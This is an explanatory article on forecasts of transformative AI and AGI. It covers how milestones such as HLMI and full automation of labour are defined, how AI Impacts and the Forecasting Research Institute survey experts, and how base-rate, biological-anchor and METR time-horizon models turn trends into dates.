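# Expert forecasts of transformative AI and AI-driven biology, and why turning points are hard to date

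## What is being forecast, and what does a bend in the curve mean?

Forecasts of transformative AI are estimates of when artificial intelligence will change the world about as much as farming or industry did. People make them by surveying AI researchers (since at least 2009), polling standing panels of experts, pooling guesses on public forecasting platforms, and building models that extend trends in computing power. Related forecasts concern what AI will do to fields of knowledge that have grown slowly for a century or more, especially biology. In some of these, medicine makes fifty or a hundred years of progress in a single decade.

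These forecasts use similar names for milestones with different thresholds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, attributes part of the disagreement about dates to these differences. But people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions.

### The milestones

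The term transformative AI (TAI) comes from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) roughly defines it as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. The paper also gives a more detailed definition, under which AI can qualify in any of three ways. It qualifies if it can do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition. It also qualifies if it can perform, at roughly human cost, the tasks behind most full-time jobs or more than half of the world's wages in 2016. The third way is for a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive the transition directly.

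Readers tend to underestimate how large this change is. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and the shift after the industrial revolution is far larger than the effect of the Black Death or the two world wars. Some writers set a much lower bar, according to *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, and apply the term to changes on the scale of electricity.

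Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) describe what a system can do, regardless of its effects. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines it more narrowly and precisely, as a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

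Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL). HLMI arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. FAOL arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a 2019 survey, uses HLMI differently, to mean machines that collectively beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks.

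Forecasters also use two narrower targets. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and writes instead of "powerful AI". His *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. The *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

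A drug trial shows how much these thresholds differ. Imagine a commercially available system that does all desk work better and more cheaply than nine in ten professionals. It can design the trial, choose the dose, write the regulatory filings, monitor side effects and analyse the results, but it cannot examine a patient or draw blood. This system meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI, which leaves out physical work. It does not meet Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI, because drawing blood is a task, or their definition of FAOL, because no machine could replace the trial nurse. The need for human volunteers does not count against it, because the survey excludes roles in which being human is itself the advantage. Whether the system meets OpenAI's definition depends on how much of the world's valuable work is physical. If robots let it do 92% of all the tasks people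 are paid for, it would meet the definition of HLMI in *Forecasting AI Progress* but still not the one used by Grace and colleagues.

It might not be transformative if regulators, hospitals and patients take as long over each trial as before, because the world may then look much the same ten years later. Karnofsky's condition about wages might count it anyway, since that condition depends only on what the AI could do. A system that only picked drug targets could be TAI while failing every other definition here, if it picked them well enough to change human life as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky wanted the term to cover such cases.

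### Dates as probabilities

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date of a milestone. Grace and colleagues built theirs by asking each respondent for three pairs of years and probabilities. Half the respondents received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years. The other half received the years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement.

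The averaged curve gives, for any year, the probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. For HLMI it passes 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. People usually quote the 50% year, which is the median. The 10% date may matter more to anyone who has to prepare, because the same group whose median was 24 years away saw a one-in-ten chance of HLMI within about four years. The 90% date marks the late end of the range, but someone who thinks there is a 15% chance that the milestone never happens has no 90% date.

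It therefore matters whether a date is conditional. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the probability that, before 2100, most panelists will agree AGI exists, and then for the year, supposing that this happens. The median expert answered 80% to the first question and 2050 to the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 0.8 gives unconditional chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), which is in the late 2050s if the conditional curve is roughly straight between 2050 and 2065. The unconditional median is therefore seven or eight years later than the conditional one. These results are approximate because medians taken over different people's answers do not multiply exactly.

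An unconditional forecast includes the possibility that the event happens later or never. *When will we have transformative AI?* (2023), a question on the public forecasting platform Metaculus, had a median of February 2039 at one reading, with 156 forecasters. The middle half of the distribution ran from February 2030 to May 2058, and 10.4% of the probability lay after 2100. This median doesn't need correcting for the possibility of "later" or "never", but it is a date for transformative AI, and the panel's 2050 is a forecast of something else.

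### Scoring a forecast

If someone gives an event a 40% chance and it doesn't happen, that doesn't by itself show the forecast was wrong, so forecasters judge probabilities over many predictions. A person is well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score measures accuracy as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

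Suppose seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who says 70% each time gets a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21. Saying 100% each time scores 0.30, and saying 50% scores 0.25. Calibration is not everything, though. A forecaster who says 90% for the seven events that happen and 10% for the three that do not scores 0.01, because they can tell the cases apart, while the first forecaster knew only the overall frequency.

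There are very few scores to average for AGI forecasts. Sarma and colleagues note that experts have no track record of predicting AGI, whatever they know about AI systems. A date forecast does yield some yes-or-no questions that can be scored. The 2023 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 will score 0.01 if HLMI hasn't arrived by then and 0.81 if it has. But a sceptic who said 1% would score 0.0001 if it hasn't, and a gap that small is almost no evidence of who understood AI better. Superforecasters, people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments, earned it mostly on questions that resolve within a year or so.

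### Knowledge curves and their shapes

A knowledge curve is any long-run measure of accumulated knowledge or its results, such as papers published, life expectancy, or drugs approved per dollar of research. Here K is the quantity measured and t is time. Most of the argument about where such curves are going is about four shapes.

In exponential growth, K rises by the same percentage each year: K(t) = K₀ × e^(gt), where K₀ is the starting level and g is the growth rate. At 2% a year, K doubles about every 35 years. On an ordinary chart the line gets steeper even though the growth rate is constant, so steepening alone doesn't show that the growth rate has risen. On a logarithmic scale, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, the line is straight.

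An S-curve levels off at a ceiling, L. Its usual formula is K(t) = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), and its proportional growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − K/L). While K is far below L, the growth rate stays close to r, so the early part of the curve looks exponential. At the midpoint, m, K has reached half of L and the growth rate has fallen to half of r. The growth rate then keeps falling towards zero.

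Growth can also be faster than exponential, when the growth rate rises with K. The simplest case is dK/dt = a × K², in which every doubling takes half as long as the one before. This formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which no real quantity can do, so it can describe growth only for a limited period. The usual reason to expect such a period is feedback, in which AI systems do research that improves AI, and the better AI does research faster.

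A bend is a lasting change in the growth rate, upward or downward. On a logarithmic scale, K then looks like two straight lines that meet at a corner. If a field growing at 2% a year bends to 4%, it will be about 10% above its old trend after five years and about 50% above it after twenty. If a single lucky discovery instead lifts the field by 10% and growth then returns to 2%, the field will be at about the same level at year five, and only data from later years can distinguish the two cases.

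### What "fifty years of progress" would take

The best-known forecast for biology is that the curve will bend upward, with progress becoming several times faster. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* quotes Amodei's prediction that AI will compress into 5 to 10 years "the progress that human biologists would have achieved over the next 50-100 years". Progress would be ten times faster if 50 years of it took 5 years, or if 100 years took 10. The other pairings give a range from five times faster (50 years in 10) to twenty times faster (100 years in 5).

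The tenfold figure is an average over the whole period, so a slow start has to be offset by a rate above tenfold later. If the rate climbs steadily from its old level to ten times that level over five years, those years produce 27.5 years of progress at the old rate. To produce fifty, a steady climb would have to end at nineteen times the old rate. For a curve that grows exponentially at 2% a year, the claim means growth of 20% a year for five to ten years.

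All this assumes that a year of progress is a fixed amount, but there is no agreed way to measure it. Amodei's main unit is the major discovery, of the kind that gave biologists gene editing or genome sequencing. He counts about one a year and thinks AI could raise that tenfold or more. In the same essay, he also uses life expectancy, which rose from about 40 to about 75 years in the twentieth century, and calls a second doubling, to 150, "on trend". This assumes that life expectancy roughly doubles each century. The historical record fits equally well with a gain of 35 years each century, which would bring life expectancy to only 110, forty years lower. The number of papers would be an even worse measure, since AI could multiply them without curing anyone.

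These forecasts also measure progress against a counterfactual. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts a century of technological progress in a decade, where a century of progress means what the world would have by 2125 if progress continued at roughly the past century's rate. Amodei instead uses what human biologists would have achieved, which could differ. If their rate of progress were going to slow by 1% a year, the next fifty years would contain only about 39 years of progress at today's pace, and fitting that into five years would take roughly eight times today's rate. Nobody will observe the world without AI, so even afterwards people could disagree about whether the forecasts came true.

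### Capability, use and results

A forecast date can refer to when a capability exists, when it is in wide use, or when its results appear in the curve. Sarma and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction, and they add that a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. The milestones refer to different stages. HLMI and FAOL require only that the capability exist, the Forecasting Research Institute's AGI must also be on sale at a tolerable price, and TAI, in its rough sense, requires the results to have appeared.

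The gaps between these dates can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a capable enough AI might help to deploy itself. The delay with electricity therefore suggests that AI's effect on productivity could also lag its adoption, but it is not a reliable estimate of how long that lag would be.

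Medical discoveries also take years to affect approvals and deaths. If a model finds an excellent drug target in 2030, companies need two years to turn it into a candidate drug, and the trials take eight, approvals would not rise until 2040. Life expectancy would rise later still, once patients had taken the drug for some years. Laboratories could make discoveries at ten times the old rate throughout the 2030s while the curves for approvals and deaths barely changed. Amodei accepts that experiments on cells, animals and people cause such delays, and expects AI to find ways around many of them over time. His 5 to 10 years start only when powerful AI exists, which in 2024 he thought could be as early as 2026 or much later, so a calendar date for the results depends on uncertain estimates of both the start and the speed of progress.

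Economists who forecast AI's effects seem to disagree mostly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) found that beliefs about this explained more of the disagreement among their experts than beliefs about how fast AI would improve.

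## What do surveys of experts say?

Surveys of AI researchers mostly put a 50% chance on human-level AI by around the middle of this century. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports an early poll, from 2012 and 2013, on when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent put the chance at 50% by around 2040 to 2050 and 90% by 2075.

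In the newest large survey, from December 2024, researchers gave an even chance that a much harder milestone, HLMI, would arrive by 2042. HLMI means machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. When the survey asked about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2098. That small change in the question shifted the forecast by 56 years, more than eight years of progress in AI had.

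### How AI Impacts runs its survey

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran this survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with almost identical questions. For the first two rounds, it invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Since 2023, it has invited everyone who recently published at any of five conferences or in one journal and whose address it can find.

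Grace writes in *FAQ* that her team tries to get a broad sample. In 2023 its invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and it paid respondents $50 each. The team also sends many reminders, which in 2022 raised the response rate from 8–9% to about 17%. In 2023 the rate was 15%, with 2,778 respondents. For the latest round, the Hungarian news site Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, or about 10%, in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of these replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

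To keep the survey short, the team gives each person a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about HLMI and 774 answered the one about FAOL, the full automation of every occupation.

Forecasts for HLMI in the 2023 survey depended heavily on which of two question formats people got. In Adamczewski's tabulation, people asked how many years it would take for HLMI to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving gave median answers of 5, 20 and 50 years. People asked for the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years gave median answers of 10%, 30% and 50%. The survey assigned the formats at random, yet the second group put an even chance twice as far away. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the even-chance date was 17 years away for the first format and 34 for the second. The second format also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. It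 isn't obvious which version is better, so AI Impacts pools them.

### From three answers to one curve

The team fits a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve whose shape depends on two adjustable numbers, to each person's three answers. With only two adjustable numbers, the curve usually can't match all three answers exactly, and some curves miss badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski repeated the analysis with more flexible curves that pass through all three points. The combined result barely changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

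The choice of how to combine the curves matters more. AI Impacts averages everyone's probability for each year. An analyst could instead take the median of people's dates. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla answer at the start of 2025, and each person's probability rises in a straight line from zero to certainty, over 10 years for Ana, 60 for Ben and 200 for Carla.

| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
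| Ana | 2026 | 2030 | 2034 |
| Ben | 2031 | 2055 | 2079 |
| Carla | 2045 | 2125 | 2205 |
| Median of the three dates | 2031 | 2055 | 2079 |
| Average of the three curves | 2027 | 2048 | 2165 |

The median follows Ben, who is always in the middle. The averaged curve reaches about 50% at the start of 2048, seven years before Ben does, because Ana has been certain for years by then, while Ben is at 38% and Carla is at 11.5%. Ana and Ben are both certain by 2085, but the average can't reach 90% until Carla reaches 70%, in 2165. Averaging the curves therefore gives a wider spread than the median, with an earlier 10% date and a later 90% date.

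Adamczewski found the same pattern in the real answers. For FAOL, the averaged curve does not reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents think full automation is very unlikely even centuries from now. The two methods give similar 50% dates for each milestone. Adamczewski prefers the median because it gives the same result whether it is taken over years or over probabilities, but he has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

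Averaging the dates themselves would be worse. The three 50% dates in the example average 2070. If Carla's line took 2,000 years instead of 200, that average would jump to 2370, while the averaged curve would reach 50% in 2054 instead of 2048. Real respondents do give answers like this. Among the people who in 2023 gave a year for a 50% chance of FAOL, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

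Averaging probabilities has the opposite weakness of almost ignoring small ones. If two people say 1% and 10%, their average is 5.5%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the average is still 5.05%. Some forecasters therefore prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies people's odds together and takes a root. In the same example, it falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. Adamczewski could not use it here because many respondents gave 0% or 100%, or had fitted curves that came very close, and a single such answer would determine the result.

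### The dates in four rounds

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, by AI Impacts, gives the number of respondents in each round. The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, except the 2022 HLMI date, which Portfolio gives as 2059 and Grace and colleagues as 2060. The dates for the fourth round come from Portfolio.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
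|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. It then came forward by twelve or thirteen years in fourteen months, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, and by another five years in the next fourteen months. The growth of the invitation list between 2022 and 2023 does not seem to explain the change between those surveys, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the two original conferences, 58% of the total, gave very similar answers to the whole group.

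The larger sample makes the average more precise, but respondents still disagree widely. Among 2023 respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of HLMI, the middle 70% of answers ranged from 7 to 50 years away.

The survey also asks about narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. Dates for these moved much less than the date for HLMI, with the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 rounds moving earlier by an average of one year. Part of the reason may be that a task already expected within five years can't move earlier by thirteen. But respondents in 2023 also gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 round, even though their date for HLMI was fourteen years earlier. Researchers do not seem to base their date for HLMI on their dates for individual tasks.

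Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, and then projected progress forward at a constant pace. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, compared with 24 years for the direct question about HLMI and 93 for the one about FAOL. However, 60% of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their careers, and 17% said it had been faster in the first, so a constant pace may not fit their experience.

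Survey answers suggest that HLMI could arrive decades before it dramatically speeds up technological progress, so a forecast date for HLMI doesn't tell us when the world will be transformed. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would be thirty years after.

### Why tasks and occupations give different dates

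An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. FAOL should therefore arrive at about the same time as HLMI or earlier, but in every survey round respondents have predicted it more than fifty years after HLMI.

One explanation is that the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues "without major negative disruption", and the FAOL question does not. Someone worried about a war or a ban on AI should then give a later date for FAOL. This probably explains some of the gap, but it could explain half a century only if respondents thought a major disruption very likely.

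The order of the questions may matter more. Before the question about full automation of labor (FAOL), respondents say when machines will be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then think of an occupation that they expect to be among the last to go, so they have a hard case in mind when they reach the question about all occupations. People answering about "every task" may picture a more average task, even though the definition covers the hardest ones.

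Respondents may also think a job is more than its separate tasks because it includes the work of fitting them together. AI Impacts does not know which explanation is right. Portfolio reports that, for the 2024 round, the survey researchers still find the size of the gap unclear and think differences in definitions and wording may contribute.

Sarma and colleagues make the gap between HLMI and full automation look more reasonable than it is. They describe HLMI as a machine that can do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a much lower bar than AI Impacts' definition. Under their description, a long wait before all jobs are automated would not be surprising.

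Adamczewski treats the two questions as versions of one question and pools the answers with equal weight. On the 2023 data, this gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Respondents still disagreed widely, and the middle half put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%. He has only moderate confidence in pooling, and a reader who thinks one of the questions produces more careful thought should not pool them. He also pools them because readers otherwise choose between the answers themselves. He checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey, and seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date and one gave both.

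The choice of question changes the result more than any choice of curve does, and more than all the change since 2016. Quoting only 2042 as the view of AI researchers is therefore incomplete, because the other question gives 2098.

### Who answers, and who doesn't

About six in seven people invited to take the 2023 survey did not take part. One reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who don't worry much about AI probably ignored it, and that they would have answered differently.

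Grace replies that the invitation does not mention risk, and that about 95% of the people who answered one question reached the end, so few seem to have left when they saw the topic. Only 10.3% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which puts a rough upper limit on how many came from the AI safety community. Among people who had thought little about those effects, the median chance given to human extinction or a similar disaster was 5%, the same as for everyone. This is good evidence against the reader's objection, but it concerns the answers about risk. Researchers who find long-range forecasting silly might skip the survey whatever they think about danger, and that could affect the forecast dates.

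Some of the known biases push the dates later. People who took their first degree in Asia expect HLMI sooner than people who studied in North America, but they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. The 2024 round probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to build its list of invitees. Sarma and colleagues mention the opposite concern, that surveys of AI researchers attract people who are optimistic about the field, which would make the dates too early.

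Experts in AI aren't necessarily good at forecasting it. Grace and colleagues point out that their respondents' answers differ so much that few can be close to the truth, and that seemingly unimportant changes in wording affect the answers. They still think an average of many rough guesses can be informative, and Grace argues that governments have to act on some guess about the future whether or not they ask for one.

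### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. Its members are AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, and a separate group from the general public also answers. Each monthly wave of questions covers a subject such as robotics, security or AI's use in AI research. If the same person gives a different answer nine months later, the change can't come from a different sample, as it could in the AI Impacts survey.

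The experts' 2050 date for AGI comes from the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance as the experts that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, but a median date of 2047 if so. (A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's results defines AGI differently from the main text, as AI that beats *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.)

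The experts' date of 2050 assumes that the panel comes to agree before 2100. Without that condition, their date is about 2057, a rough estimate made by multiplying their conditional probabilities by 0.8 and interpolating linearly between 2050 and 2065.

This shortcut can be several years off when it starts from medians. Suppose three panelists give chances of 95%, 80% and 50%, and conditional dates of 2060, 2040 and 2050, respectively. Their medians are 80% and 2050, the same as the panel's, so the shortcut again gives 2057. But if each person's curve rises at the panel's rate, the three reach an unconditional 50% chance in 2061, 2047 and 2100, respectively. The median of those dates is 2061, four years later than the shortcut gives.

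LEAP also asks about AI's effects, using a scale from the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture, and level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Levels 9 and 10 are close to what transformative AI means. Experts on average gave AI a 24% chance of reaching level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance of reaching level 10, a total of 35%. The superforecasters' total was 31.5%.

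This 35% is higher than the experts' chance of AGI, which is about 20% by 2039. Some of the difference must come from comparing a mean with medians, since a few high answers can pull up the mean of 35%, and the 20% comes from medians. But both forecasts could also be right, because AI might transform the world while still failing to beat professionals in some occupations, and the AGI question requires it to beat them in every mainly non-physical one.

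### When the panel is the judge

In its question about AGI, LEAP asks forecasters to predict what the panel will say. Nobody can look up whether AGI exists as they would a share price, so the panel decides. This ensures that the question will have an answer even if AI develops in a way that the definition did not cover.

The drawback is that panelists have to forecast each other's judgments. Someone who expects AGI in 2045, and expects colleagues to take three years to accept it, should answer 2048. The panel could also agree too early. Testing a system against professionals in every non-physical occupation would take enormous effort, so members may rely on a general impression of what AI can do. Most of the people who vote in 2050 will also be different from those answering now.

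Such forecasts are easy to misunderstand. An earlier LEAP question described several scenarios for AI in 2030, including one with "rapid" progress, and asked what share of the panel would say that each was closest to what had happened. The average expert said 23% for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After criticism, notably from a commentator who writes as titotal, it changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose that scenario. The discussion below the institute's *Introducing LEAP* records the change.

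The two statements can mean different things. One panelist might see a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone on the panel will call it rapid, and a 77% chance that nobody will. Another might be sure that the evidence will be mixed and that exactly 23% of the panel will call it rapid. Both should answer 23%, but the second panelist sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario. The expected share is certain to equal the probability only if the panel will always be unanimous.

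The first version had spread by then or soon after. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), who writes a technology blog, summarised the result as "only a 23% chance" of that scenario. The AGI question avoids this confusion because it asks for the probability that more than half the panel will agree.

### What has changed since 2024

The newest AI Impacts data were about 21 months old when the results came out in September 2026 and are now two years old. Researchers might answer quite differently today, since their forecast date for HLMI moved by twelve or thirteen years in the fourteen months before October 2023. Evidence of their current views comes from smaller or less representative groups.

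The Romanian technology site Playtech, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, reports a poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October 2026. In the poll, 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% within three to five, so about two thirds think it is here or expect it within five years. The poll's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI, because it requires only a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, with no physical work and no condition about cost. More than half of the respondents also said that reaching AGI will take a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with such early dates unless they expect the breakthrough very soon. A poll of 103 people is limited evidence about the views of the field as a whole.

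AI Impacts probably reaches too few staff at the leading AI companies, who expect more from AI than the public does. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of responding staff at Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. More than half of the staff think AI could handle at least four fifths of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of US workers think the same of their own jobs. Anthropic's staff see the newest systems before anyone else, but they also chose to work at a company founded on the belief that AI would become very powerful, so their answers can't stand in for those of the researchers AI Impacts misses at other firms.

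The forecasts of people who work on AI safety have shifted further. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), this group's most extreme fears used to be about a time perhaps a decade away and are now about the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, wrote that an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 "after all". The magazine calls the most alarming predictions outliers even within the group.

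LEAP is the only one of these sources that asked the same people the same question twice, and it found a much smaller change. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts raised their average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on Silver's scale, and superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first answer. The spring wave closed in May 2026, before METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November that AI development at Anthropic was already going roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI.

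## How do models turn trends into dates?

A model calculates a date from a measured quantity and a rule for extending it, whereas a survey collects the dates people expect. Base-rate models use only the time people have already spent trying to build a technology. Compute-based models estimate how much computing power a transformative system would need and when somebody could afford it. Task-length models extend the growth in the length of task that AI can complete. Sarma and colleagues report that the central estimates of compute-based models now fall in the 2030s, earlier than the survey dates. Every one of these models needs at least one number that nobody can measure, and a different guess can move the date by years or decades.

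### Base rates

The simplest model is a rule from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used it to calculate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. It assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and that beforehand every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes, the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(n + 2), and the next k trials all fail with probability (n + 1)/(n + k + 1).

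AI became a research field in 1956, so by 2026 researchers had tried for 70 years without building AGI, though a fifth of researchers in the Cybernews poll think it already exists. If each year is a trial, the chance of ten more failures is 71/81, which leaves about a 12% chance of success within ten years. The chance of success reaches 50% in 2097, 71 years after 2026. Each further year of failure pushes this date back by two years.

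The ten-year chance depends heavily on the starting date. If serious attempts began with the deep learning boom of 2012, there are only 14 failures to count, and the chance rises to 40%. Starting in 1943, with the first mathematical model of a neural network, lowers it to 11%. Changing the trial from a year to a month or a decade keeps the answer between 11% and 13%. But if the trial is a year of one researcher's work, and the next ten years include as many researcher-years as the previous seventy, the chance is about 50%.

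Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, tried to fix the worst flaw in Laplace's rule, its starting estimate, in *Semi-informative Priors over AI Timelines* (2021). In 1956 the rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Davidson replaced the initial 50% with a much lower figure, based on how often other ambitious research goals have succeeded. If the first trial succeeds with probability 1/m, the next trial's chance of success after n failures is 1/(m + n), and the chance that the next k trials all fail is (m + n − 1)/(m + n + k − 1). With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the ten-year chance from 2026 is 2.6%. With 1 in 100, it is 5.6%.

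Davidson also counted trials by growth in research effort and computing power, which gives higher chances because both have grown quickly. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. He called these priors "semi-informative" because they leave out evidence about how close AI is to AGI. The 12% and 2.6% estimates would be the same whether the best program of 2026 played draughts or proved theorems, so a forecaster should use them only as a starting point and then adjust for what AI can do.

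### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known compute-based model in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020). She first asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody knew, so she used biology to make a range of estimates, which she called anchors. A human brain performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 30 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so learning over a human lifetime takes about 10²⁴ operations. At the high end, she estimated about 10⁴¹ operations for all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to humans. Her other anchors lay between these two, and she gave each anchor a weight.

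Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford that much computation. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, chips get cheaper, and companies spend more on each training run. She assumed, roughly, that the first two each halve the cost of training every 2.5 years and that spending doubles every 2 years. Counting the gains from better algorithms, the computation a developer can afford then doubles 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 times a year. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. At this pace developers would reach the lifetime anchor in 2021, a middle figure of 10³⁴ in about 2047, and the evolution anchor in about 2065. The last date is too early because spending can't keep doubling for 45 years, and Cotra capped it at a share of the economy.

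Seventeen orders of magnitude in the requirement therefore become about 45 years in the date. Cotra's median for transformative AI was about 2050.

In 2022 Ajeya Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to about 2040. She had come to think that AI would be transformative if it could automate research and development, a lower bar than she had previously set. She also thought that training on short tasks might be enough, which would reduce the computation required. Neither change came from new biology or from the price of chips. The low end of her range was based on the computation a human brain performs from birth to adulthood. Developers have since trained models with more than ten times that amount and better algorithms, but the results were not transformative in her sense, so that estimate was too low.

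The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the brain's energy and computation are a poor guide to how engineers will build a mind, since engineers don't have to copy evolution's method. The defence is that evolution's computation at least gives a rough upper limit on the amount needed, because a developer with that much could in principle repeat the search. But an upper limit of 10⁴¹ operations rules out very little, and the middle of the distribution depends on the author's weights.

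### Time horizons

METR measures an AI model's time horizon from its performance on tasks, without estimating what a brain does. It has skilled people carry out a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its success rate as tasks get longer. The task length at which the curve crosses 80% is the model's 80% time horizon. The 50% horizon is always longer.

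Models soon master ordinary tests, which leaves no long trend to extend. The common unit solves this problem. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR's first study combined three sets of tasks to cover six years of models. The easiest set had 66 single steps of software work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The hardest set included research problems designed so that most experts can make progress in eight hours.

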